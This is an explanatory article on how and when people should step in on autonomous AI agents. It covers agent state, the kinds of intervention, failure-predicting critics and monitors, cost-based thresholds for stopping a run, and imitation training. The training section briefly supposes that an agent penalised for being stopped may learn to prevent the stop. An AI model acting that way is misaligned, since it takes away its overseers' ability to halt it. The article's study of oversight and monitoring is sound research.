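# Human intervention and handoff when autonomous AI agents fail

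## Agents, their state, and the ways a person can step in

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps. It combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for running commands, editing files, operating websites and calling other companies' services. People use agents to write code, look after servers, fill in forms and move data. An agent's operator is the person responsible for it while it runs. The operator may be the user who typed the request, a supervisor watching several agents at once, or a remote driver.

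When an agent makes a mistake, the operator can send it a message, stop the run or take over the work. An intervention is any outside act that changes a run in progress. Sometimes an intervention makes things worse than leaving the agent alone would have. To see how, one needs to know how an agent works and where the record of its work is kept.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record so far, reasons about what to do next, and requests an action. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the record as an observation. The model then reads the updated record, and the loop repeats.

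Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example of this cycle. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It reads the source and test files, edits the source file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The model has no more tool calls to request, so it reports the fix in a sentence and the loop ends. A bigger job can take dozens of tool calls.

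The time-ordered record of reasoning, actions and observations is the agent's trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop into one line. If g is the goal and τ≤t is the trace up to step t, then the next action is

a(t+1) ~ π( · | g, τ≤t)

where π is the agent's policy, a set of probabilities over possible actions, and the sign ~ means "drawn from". A fact that appears in neither the goal nor the trace has no influence on the next action, however important it is in the world outside. And because the action is a random draw, the same agent in the same position may act differently on two occasions.

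An agent can sometimes resolve its own error without outside help, which is called self-recovery. In one trace that Duan and colleagues use as an example, an agent searching for flights clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. One step later it recognises the problem, and three steps after that it reopens the airline's site to resume the search. An operator who saw it type into the wrong box would have had good reason to step in, even though the agent turned out not to need help.

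### Three places where the state lies

Agent state is everything someone would need to continue the work correctly, and it is not all stored in one place. It consists of the goal, the limits, what is done, what the agent has tried, what is still uncertain, and the condition of any outside system the agent has changed.

Part of an agent's state is in the working context, the text that the model reads at each call, which has a maximum size. *Scroll*, the system in *Context as an Environment* (2026), makes this limit explicit by keeping the full session outside the model and passing the model only a bounded "working view". Other harnesses summarize older material when space runs out, and *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that instructions from early in a conversation can be lost in the process. The working context is also the least durable of the three places.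 It holds the half-finished plan and the current guess about what is wrong, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these disappear when the context resets or the process dies, unless they have been saved elsewhere.

The second place is stored files, which include the code and documents the agent has edited, its logs, the saved session transcript and any notes it keeps for later runs. Files survive a crash, but they contain only what a person or program saved.

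The remaining state is in outside systems, such as databases, mail servers, payment services and other people's websites. The agent can inspect and change these only through the interfaces their owners provide. What it sees may be incomplete or out of date, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses. A mistake that would only produce wrong text in a chatbot can delete a file or transfer money unintentionally when an agent makes it.

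Rewinding the state stored in one place leaves the state stored elsewhere unchanged. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data-cleaning agent that updates records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores only the local files, the old report comes back but the updates remain in the database.

Engineers sometimes divide an agent's state more finely. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, separate the transcript of one run from the memory that persists across runs, and group local files with outside systems as the agent's "environment". They also note that the server running the model can keep intermediate results from earlier turns, so text that a rollback has removed from the prompt may still affect later decisions.

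An agent's state transparency is the extent to which another party can learn its state accurately and in time to act on it. An operator watching a chat window sees part of the working context, some of the files if they are open, and often none of the database.

### The ladder of interventions

Interventions can be roughly ordered by how much control passes from the agent to the person. One that transfers more control does not necessarily repair more.

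The most limited way to step in is to send a message, which adds to what the model reads. In GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, the harness puts the new text in a queue and inserts it before the next call to the model. This changes only the working context. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* states that a message sent during a run does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. When the system reports the message as accepted, the message is in the queue, but the model may not have acted on it.

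A correction tells the agent that something it did or planned is wrong, and what to do instead. In GitHub's example, a user asks for a login module that uses sessions, then writes mid-run that it should use tokens. The agent changes its next steps, but any code it has already written for sessions stays on disk until the agent removes it. LangChain, which publishes the LangGraph library for building agents, also lets a person edit a run's saved state directly. The edit changes what the agent treats as true, but not the outside world.

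Undo, or rollback, returns a system to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint. Claude Code users can restore the conversation, the files, or both. Rewinding only the conversation leaves edits in the files that the agent has no record of making, while rewinding only the files leaves the conversation describing edits that no longer exist. According to Anthropic, restoring both still misses changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and most changes that people make by hand. Checkpoints also don't cover remote databases and services. For remote services, Guo and colleagues' system issues compensating actions, which are operations that reverse an earlier change. This works where the service offers a suitable reversal, so it can't undo a sent email.

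When an agent pauses for a person, LangGraph saves its state and waits indefinitely. Prices, stock levels and policies can change in the meantime, so LangChain advises developers to have the agent read them again before it acts. When the agent resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted unit of work from its beginning, so any action that came before the pause in that unit happens a second time. This is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, as with setting a customer's address. Repeating the step that adds a new customer, however, usually creates a duplicate record.

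A stop ends the activity. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the running tool call at once, whereas a typed correction waits for the call to finish. A cancelled request may still take effect. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside tools, a cancellation can arrive after the server has completed the work, and a server may ignore a cancellation if it cannot cancel the request. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a design decision: a system may abort immediately or finish the current step, and someone has to decide how to clean up afterwards. Stops also differ in how much context they preserve. Claude Code saves its transcript, so a user can reopen the session, while a new session starts with an empty context. If the harness has saved nothing, killing the process erases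 the working context but leaves every change to files and outside systems in place.

A takeover, in which another party continues the task in the agent's place, is at the top. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, allowed this. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, a user could pause or stop the agent at any time, take control, and hand it back. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent asked the user to take over the browser at a login page. Such a request for a person to step in is an escalation. The product captured no screenshots while the user typed, which helped protect passwords. After the return of control, or handback, the agent tried to continue from its earlier state, with a gap in its trace where the person had worked.

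A person who takes over has the browser, the files and the database, but may not have the agent's working context. A handoff transfers the task together with its state and the authority to act on it, but a person can easily take over without a handoff.

### An invented example: the record migration

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies the records in batches and stalls after 6,000, with no new output and no error message. The operator waits, then kills the process and runs the job again with the same instruction. The second run copies all 10,000 records, starting from the first. The new database adds a row for every insertion, so it ends up with 16,000 rows, 6,000 of them duplicates.

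The second run lacked one piece of state, the list of records already moved. Before the kill, the working context held that information as a tool result for each batch, and the new database held it as the 6,000 rows themselves. The kill erased the working context. The rows survived, but the instruction gave the second run no reason to check them, and the operator did not check either. Stored files could have held a third copy if the agent had kept a progress log. Part of the problem was that the goal survived the restart unchanged, because "move these 10,000 records" is a safe instruction when the database is empty but not when it already contains 6,000 of them.

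*CarryOn* (2026), a method for managing long runs, keeps a compact state with separate fields for completed work, remaining obligations and the next operation. In the migration, the field for completed work would have been enough to start the second run at record 6,001, if it was accurate and remained available after the process ended. A full handoff would have included more, such as the reason for the stall.

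The operator could also have checked the new database before rerunning anything. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends that agents also verify the result of an unclear failure before retrying, since the action may already have succeeded. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* notes that the final screenshot occasionally appears blank even though the task has completed, and asks users to review the result before they try again.

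*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a limit of checking. Suppose the migration stalled because a request to insert a batch timed out. The caller cannot tell whether the request was lost, the database did the work but its reply was lost, or the request is still travelling. In the last case, the operator could count 6,000 rows, restart from record 6,001, and then have the delayed batch arrive and duplicate the rows just inserted. A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to each write so that the receiving service, if it supports such keys, carries out the write at most once. Had the new database accepted customer numbers as keys, the operator could have rerun all 10,000 records without creating duplicates. The harm in the example therefore came from the kill, the lost list, the unchecked rerun, and a database that accepted the same customer twice.

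### What it means to say that an intervention made things worse

We can't conclude from this story that the intervention made things worse, or that the operator should have left the agent alone, because we don't know what would have happened without the intervention.

If the agent was waiting for a slow reply and would have finished by itself ten minutes later, the intervention turned a good migration into a bad one. If it would have restarted from the first record without any help, the 6,000 duplicates were coming anyway and the operator made no difference. Such a restart is quite possible. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that rewrite and rerun their code after it fails partway through, when some writes have already taken effect. Or the agent might have hung forever, leaving 4,000 customers out of the new system. Whether 6,000 duplicates are worse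 than 4,000 missing customers depends on what the company does with the records. Duplicates may be easy to merge on a quiet weekend but cause serious trouble on the day the invoices go out.

The word "otherwise" also needs a precise meaning. The operator's kill and blind rerun did harm in every version of the story when compared with a kill followed by a check of the database. That comparison concerns how to intervene, which is a separate question from whether to intervene at all, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

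Comparing runs with and without interventions can also mislead, because operators tend to step in when a run already looks bad. Runs with an intervention can therefore end badly more often than runs without one, even if every intervention helped a little. A good ending doesn't prove that the operator rescued the run either, since the agent might have recovered without help.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

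Nobody can observe the same run both with and without an intervention, so the closest substitute is a paired experiment, in which researchers start two runs from the same position and intervene in only one. Because an agent's actions are random draws, researchers need many such pairs before a difference in outcomes is good evidence that the intervention caused it, and even then the evidence may hold only for the intervention and tasks they tested. Li's benchmark similarly holds the task, the simulated world and the fault fixed to compare models, harnesses and recovery policies.

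Such experiments are often less realistic. Experimenters may plant the fault and script the intervention, and planted faults may differ from those that agents produce by themselves. Trofimov and Novikov examine failures that arose naturally in agents' code, which is closer to ordinary use, but they have no matching unaltered run to compare with each one. They are therefore careful about claiming that a failure caused a later wrong write, since the write may be an ordinary planning error that would have occurred anyway.

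A scripted intervention also leaves out the person. Studies with human participants measure what people notice about an agent, how well they understand its state and what they do next. When researchers assign displays or procedures at random, these studies can show which ones help. But participants usually work for about an hour on somebody else's problem, and an operator on a night shift with a real customer database may behave differently.

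Field experiments use random assignment in real work. They can show the average effect of giving people a tool or a rule under actual pressures, but they may not show which step in the causal chain produced it. Usage records cover far more runs than any experiment and are the natural place to learn how often and when people interrupt agents. Because users chose when to interrupt, a raw comparison of outcomes in these records has the same selection bias as comparing the health of hospital patients with that of people who stayed home.

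Case reports include details that averages leave out, such as who saw what, which command ran, and what was still in progress at the time. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a sequence of events can happen. Case reports cannot show how often it happens, because people are far more likely to write up a case where stopping an agent destroyed data than one where the stop worked.

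## When interrupting an agent helps and when it harms

Intervening can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Anyone who intervenes often will do some of both, so whether intervention helps overall depends on which happens more. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) expresses this as a short formula and tests it with a program that predicts agents' failures well. Acting on the program's predictions often made the agents perform worse.

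### Counting rescues and disruptions

Suppose researchers run an agent on N tasks without intervening, then run it on the same tasks with an intervention. Each task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the intervention | Succeeds with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | A | C (recoveries) |
| **Succeeds without it** | B (disruptions) | D |

The unaided agent fails on A + C tasks, so its baseline failure rate is p = (A + C)/N. The recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), is the share of the unaided agent's successes that the intervention turns into failures.

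Tasks in A and D end the same way in both runs, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C/N equals p·r and B/N equals (1 − p)·d,

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is larger than d − p·d, which is the same as p·(r + d) being larger than d. The intervention therefore raises the success rate only if

p > d/(r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues estimated the three rates in a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks. The unaided agent failed 89 percent of the time (p = 0.89), and the intervention recovered about 12 percent of the failures (r = 0.12) and disrupted about 56 percent of the successes (d = 0.56). The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, and the agent's failure rate is above it. Out of 100 such tasks, the intervention would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and disrupt about 6.2 of the 11 successes. Because the unaided agent succeeds so rarely, the intervention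 raises the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points even though it disrupts more than half of the successes.

If an agent fails only 30 percent of the time, with the same r and d, then in 100 runs the intervention rescues 3.6 of the 30 failures and spoils 39.2 of the 70 successes, so the success rate falls by about 36 percentage points.

The formula is true by definition for completed runs, but its forecasts are only as good as the estimates of r and d, and a pilot of 50 tasks gives rough ones. The gain in the first example would vanish if r were 0.07 instead of 0.12, a difference of about two recoveries among 45 failures. When Vasudev and colleagues ran the same agent on the full set of 202 household tasks, it failed 94 percent of the time without help. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points, but the interventions they tried produced gains of only 1.1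 to 2.8 points.

### A test with an accurate critic

In the main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues ran three language models as agents (Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1) on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, GAIA has assistant tasks that need web use and reasoning, and ALFWorld has household chores in a text simulation.

The critic was a second, much smaller model, trained on 7,636 steps from HotPotQA and GAIA runs to estimate whether a run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a random example from the failed runs than to one from the successful runs. Random guessing would score 0.5.

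When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60 percent, the system used one of two interventions. In undo-and-retry, it reversed the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent choose again. In the added warning, it let the action go ahead but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. The critic could step in at most three times per run. The researchers tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely, which gave four variants for each agent and benchmark.

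| Benchmark | Agent | Success unaided | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
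| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even with the best variant in each case, the effect ranges from a loss of 30.0 points to a gain of 2.8. No variant beat the unaided agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The gains on ALFWorld are small, and only Qwen's 2.8-point gain is distinguishable from chance. Qwen failed 81 percent of GAIA tasks without help and still did worse with the critic, because a high failure rate helps only if the intervention can correct a fair share of the failures.

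No person took part in the experiment. The critic produced a number, and the warning was always the same sentence, with no indication of what was wrong. A human operator might recover more runs by naming the mistake, or disrupt more by misreading the trace, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Why one agent collapsed

When a critic interrupted its runs, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 40 percent of its successes on HotPotQA and about two thirds on GAIA. Much of this loss came from interruptions at the start. In all the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues traced, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps without intervention. The critic interrupted, the agent abandoned its correct answer and tried something else, and the new attempt triggered the critic again.

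When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately had the answer, Laurie Metcalf. After the critic interrupted, it began to search, which triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. Interruptions also raised the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs with no answer from 3.3 percent to 46.1 percent. But they sometimes help. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first guessed wrong, and the interruptions led it to research the question and find the right answer.

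Calibration can't be the main reason interruptions hurt MiniMax more than GLM, though Vasudev and colleagues give it part of the blame. It cut the number of interruptions per task by 71 percent for GLM but by only 3 percent for MiniMax. But with the raw probabilities, before calibration, GLM received 2.5 interruptions per task and MiniMax 2.8, and GLM still lost at most 3 points on HotPotQA while MiniMax lost at least 26. Differences in the agents' training are one possible cause. MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7 to 24.7 percent, when the researchers replaced the standard warning with a short explanation of the objection written for the situation.

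One recommendation is to block interventions during the first two steps. This suits questions that an agent can often answer immediately. On ALFWorld, where agents almost never succeed immediately, a stricter rule that allowed only late interventions removed Qwen's gain from intervention. Qwen succeeded on 4.3 percent of tasks with late undo-and-retry, compared with 5.8 percent with no critic.

### Why a better critic adds little

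Vasudev and colleagues also tried larger critics, but none predicted as well as the original. They trained four versions with 14 billion parameters, over twenty times the original's size. Three reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 and the fourth only 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the original. They suspect that the training data, which came from only two benchmarks, were too narrow for a larger model to benefit. They tested only the larger critics' predictions and never let them interrupt an agent.

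A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. For undo-and-retry on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, this calculated ceiling is 4.0 points for MiniMax, 4.7 for GLM and 7.7 for Qwen. The paper reports these as the "4 to 8" point limit of perfect prediction. Its conclusion gives the limit as 1 to 3 points and credits the same analysis, but that range matches the gains measured with the imperfect critic on ALFWorld's household tasks, which were 0.5, 1.1 and 2.8 points. Neither range is a general limit, since with the pilot's values a perfect critic would gain 0.89 × 0.12, or nearly 11 points.

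The ceilings can also be used to estimate r and d. Out of every hundred tasks, MiniMax failed 36 alone, and its ceiling implies that undo-and-retry rescued 4 of them. Its success rate still fell by 25.5 points, so the intervention must have disrupted about 29.5 of its 64 successes, over seven for every rescue. That puts r at 0.11, d at 0.46 and the threshold at 0.81, far above its failure rate of 0.36. (A table in the paper's appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which is inconsistent with such a large drop.) For Qwen, the same arithmetic gives 7.7 rescues and 10 disruptions per hundred tasks, so a more selective trigger could have produced a net gain, though a modest one.

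The trained critic chose when to interrupt little better than chance. Qwen succeeded on 57 percent of HotPotQA tasks alone, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent when it was interrupted just as often but at random moments.

Running the agent twice and keeping the better result has more potential. With a perfect judge to choose between the two runs, Qwen's success rate would rise by 11 points. Out of every 100 tasks, the first attempt fails 43, and a plain second attempt solves about 11 of those, which is more than undo-and-retry rescued. Some "recoveries" and "disruptions" in paired runs are therefore due to chance, which cancels out in the net change but inflates both r and d. Running twice is also an option only where two runs do no harm, which rules out tasks such as sending invoices.

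### Interventions aimed at a particular fault

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of the random variation between runs. They made the agent always choose its most likely next words, copied each run at a chosen moment, and intervened in only one copy. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, worked on ALFWorld tasks. The intervention was a refresh, in which the harness checked the environment again and showed the agent the result. In some runs, they had first replaced one of the agent's observations with an outdated one.

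Among 106 tasks, refreshing an agent whose information was correct rescued 2 tasks and disrupted 6. When the agent was working from an observation two steps old, refreshing it rescued 17 and disrupted 10. Neither net effect is clearly different from zero on its own, but the pattern fits the formula, in which an operation's recovery rate depends on the state of the agent that receives it. In a separate comparison, a full refresh rescued 10 tasks, and a refresh that hid its result from the agent rescued 8 of the same 10, so the fresh information was not the main source of the benefit.

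Xiao and colleagues then trained a selective policy that estimates the chance of success with and without a refresh, and refreshes only when doing so would improve that chance enough. Over 300 runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 percent, with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions, and never interfered with an agent whose information was correct.

More specific help can work better. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for particular failures, such as loops or claims that the observations don't support, and gives the agent advice that resolved similar failures before. They copied 200 runs at the moment of intervention and gave advice to only one copy of each. The copy with advice got a higher final score in 74 pairs, a lower one in 25 and the same in 101. In a simulated online shop, the agent earned an average reward of 0.170 unaided and 0.468 with Sentry.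 When the system intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, the reward fell to 0.136.

An older tool that Ji and colleagues tested shows what the check is for. It warns the agent whenever a page has stayed unchanged. On one shopping task, the warning stopped a search loop. On a later task, it appeared after the agent had correctly selected product options, because selecting them doesn't change the page either. The agent then left the page and lost its selections.

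All these agents were weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger agent has a lower p, which counts against intervening, but it may also have a lower d if it can carry on correctly after needless advice. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tests intervention on a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, working in a computer terminal. A small decision model could advise the agent to investigate, change approach or check its work at set moments, such as after repeated errors or when the agent declared itself finished. The agent passed 73.0 percent of attempts both with and without this advice, which raised the cost per attempt by 19 percent. With random advice at the same moments, the pass rate was about the same and the cost did not rise.

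Nothing like MiniMax's collapse occurred, but the advice had little to improve. When the agent working alone declared itself finished, it was right 87 percent of the time. The decision model could distinguish correct declarations from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but 79 percent of the declarations it doubted were correct, so most of its requests to check again concerned work that was already right. The test had only 21 tasks, each attempted three times, and could have missed a true effect of ten points in either direction.

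### Errors that agents fix by themselves

An operator watching a run sees a single mistake, such as a click in the wrong field, and has to decide whether to intervene. In Duan and colleagues' flight-search example, the agent corrected such a click itself. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models proposed labels for the errors in these traces, and three researchers checked the labels. The final labels covered 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725 without help.

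The share was 54.8 percent in desktop and browser tasks from the benchmark OSWorld, and 32.8 percent in a separate set of web tasks. Different agents performed the two sets, so the gap may come from the agents, the tasks or both. When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps in OSWorld and three in the web tasks, so an operator who reads the trace before acting may find that the problem has gone. But a few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps in OSWorld and 48 on the web. Agents usually noticed a mistake quickly, often within about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied more.

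Newer models recovered more often. On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6 percent of its errors, compared with 60.9 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between the two Claude models remained about 20 points when Duan and colleagues looked only at tasks on which all three models had made errors. People who step in as readily as suited the older model would therefore interrupt the newer one needlessly more often.

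One unresolved error seems to be enough to make most runs fail. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of runs in which they resolved every error, but in 18.0 percent of runs in which they resolved only some, no better than the 20.6 percent in which they resolved none. The comparison doesn't prove that recovery causes completion, since an easy task makes both more likely. Agents also recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors that resembled one they had already fixed in the same run, compared with 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first fix, or some types of error may be easier to fix each time.

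An operator deciding whether to wait would need to know, when the error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict this from the goal and up to five recent steps, including the one with the error. Its macro-F1 score was 73 to 74 percent for the three models. Macro-F1 combines the share of cases in a class that the predictor finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, then averages the result over recovered and unrecovered errors.

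ReCoF missed between 25 and 41 percent of the errors that the agents never fixed, and about 30 percent of the errors it marked as lasting went away without help. The test was also easier than real supervision, because the researchers told ReCoF which step contained the error. An error that the agent won't fix is a good candidate for help, but the researchers never acted on ReCoF's predictions, so they didn't measure whether help would have worked or what it would have disrupted.

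### New instructions in the middle of a task

People also interrupt agents because they have changed their minds or left something out. Their message then contains information that the agent can't get by thinking again. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. They rewrote each request in three ways, so that the user leaves out a detail and adds it later, gets a detail wrong and revises it, or imposes an unnecessary condition and retracts it. The message normally arrived 60 percent of the way through the run, and all three versions had the same correct answer.

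After a message added a detail, the six models tested completed between about 22 percent (Mistral-Large-3) and 55 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of the tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message.

When users added a detail, Opus completed 70 tasks that it would otherwise have failed and failed 1 of the 22 that it would otherwise have completed. That makes r about 0.49 and d about 0.05, so the formula gives a threshold below 0.1. When users retracted a condition, Mistral completed 21 tasks that it would otherwise have failed, but failed 10 of the 21 that it would otherwise have completed, which gives a threshold of 0.77. Its failure rate was 0.87, above the threshold, so the message helped on balance despite these losses.

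These recovery rates are much higher than those for the critic's warnings, mainly because of how the test was designed. Without the message, the agent lacked a fact it needed or was following a wrong instruction, so the unaided runs were bound to do badly. The comparison shows how much r depends on whether the person has something to tell the agent, but it doesn't show that interrupting an agent is usually harmless.

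Agents often continued with part of the old plan even when they had the right information. In one task, the user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent had requested a route from the city centre, the user wrote that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form and described the old route in its answer. In the successful run, it updated the starting point and had the site recalculate both routes before replying.

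Later messages were harder to handle for only some models. If stale assumptions are the problem, they should be harder for all models, because more of the work already depends on those assumptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47.3 percent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 42.4 percent when it came at four fifths. Opus's completion rate rose from 47.3 to 57.0 percent, perhaps because it could reuse more of its earlier work. Zou and colleagues also report steep declines for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but they print identical figures for both models at three of the four positions, so at least one set must be a mistake.

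### When a single failure is very costly

So far every failure has counted the same. A wrong trivia answer and a deleted database each lower the success rate by one task, and no average over tasks can separate them. To do so, one has to put values into the formula. Let b be the benefit of turning a failure into a success, h the cost of turning a success into a failure, and c the cost of the intervention itself, such as staff time or extra computing. Then

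net benefit = p·r·b − (1 − p)·d·h − c

and intervening is worthwhile if

p > (d·h + c)/(r·b + d·h)

This reduces to the earlier rule when b and h are both 1 and c is 0. If preventing a failure is worth 20 times as much as preserving a success, the threshold for the pilot's r of 0.12 and d of 0.56 drops from 0.82 to 0.19. The agent that fails 30 percent of the time, which the intervention badly harmed before, is then worth interrupting. The weights can also favor leaving the agent alone, as in the selective policy of Xiao and colleagues, which counted a likely disruption twice as heavily as a likely rescue.

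Doctors have long reasoned like this. *The threshold model revisited* describes a rule by Pauker and Kassirer, who assigned a value to each of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who does or does not have the disease. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the threshold at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. This threshold can be very low or very high. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). For agents, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the risk that a run will fail from the "intervention advantage", which depends on whether acting now would change the outcome.

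An agent that is stopped for good doesn't complete its task, so r is zero and the original threshold is 1. Success rates alone therefore never justify stopping an agent. Stopping is justified only by what it saves, which is sometimes only money. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that ends coding runs it predicts will fail. The monitor reduced the text that the model had to process and produce by 34 percent, but it also ended about 14 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

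Sometimes it is a disaster. Let s be the chance that the run succeeds if left alone, V the value of that success, q the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and K the cost of the catastrophe. If a stop prevents the catastrophe and costs c, it is justified when

q·K > s·V + c

In the invented record migration, suppose the agent is about to delete the old database, and the operator isn't sure the copy is complete. The agent has a 95 percent chance of finishing correctly. If losing the records would do 1,000 times as much harm as finishing today would do good, and stopping the agent does almost no harm in itself, the operator should stop it whenever the chance of losing them is above about 1 in 1,000. That threshold is far below any in the experiments, and most such stops will prove unnecessary. A pause is better still if the agent can resume from it, because the operator then loses only some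 time, not the whole value of the run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises organisations using agents to set intervention thresholds according to their risk tolerance and the severity of the problem.

The argument for interrupting holds only if a missed failure does much more harm than an unnecessary stop. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated robot arms for which a failed attempt wasted only time, and a stop meant resetting the scene and starting again. Even a detector that recognised every failing attempt at the outset could save time overall only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the good attempts. Above that, the unnecessary resets took more time than the early stops saved.

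The stop must also come in time and do no damage of its own. If it has only an even chance of preventing the loss, the operator in the example should stop the agent when the risk reaches about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If killing the process would leave the records half moved, c should include the cost of cleaning up. The risk of disaster, q, is the hardest number to obtain. Fifty pilot tasks without a disaster are still compatible with a disaster rate of nearly 6 percent, so the outcomes of a small trial can't establish that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. The operator has to judge the risk from what the agent is about to do, which tools it can use, and whether anyone could undo the result.

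## How training shapes an agent's response to correction

The critic barely affected GLM-4.7 but greatly reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success, perhaps partly because the two models were trained differently. An agent trained only on flawless work has no examples of recovering when something goes wrong, and one that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to prevent the stop. Much of the research on both problems comes from robotics, where a person can take the controls and researchers can train the same machine in several ways.

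### Why copying good work is not enough

The simplest way to train an agent from examples is behavioral cloning, which means recording an expert doing the task and teaching the agent to choose the same action in each situation. Its weakness is that good recordings contain few mistakes, and therefore few of the situations that follow a mistake. For example, a driving program might copy a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the program drifts towards the edge, it reaches a position that the recordings don't cover. Its next steering command is then more likely to be wrong, which may take it further out. A language-model agent has a similar problem, because each action enters the trace that the model reads before choosing the next one.

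Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the chance that the agent departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

expected cost of the agent ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT²

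The bound εT² contains a square because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to mistakes at up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, the most that a 100-step task can contain. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that an agent that is right 99 percent of the time in familiar situations could fail at every step.

That is a worst case. For a more concrete one, suppose the agent gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It would complete all 100 steps correctly about 37 percent of the time and get about 37 steps wrong on average. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would get only 1 step wrong on average.

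DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. The expert first performs the task, and the agent trains on the recordings. Then the agent performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The new labels join the old data, the agent trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting agents satisfies

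expected cost of the agent ≤ expected cost of the expert + uεT + a constant

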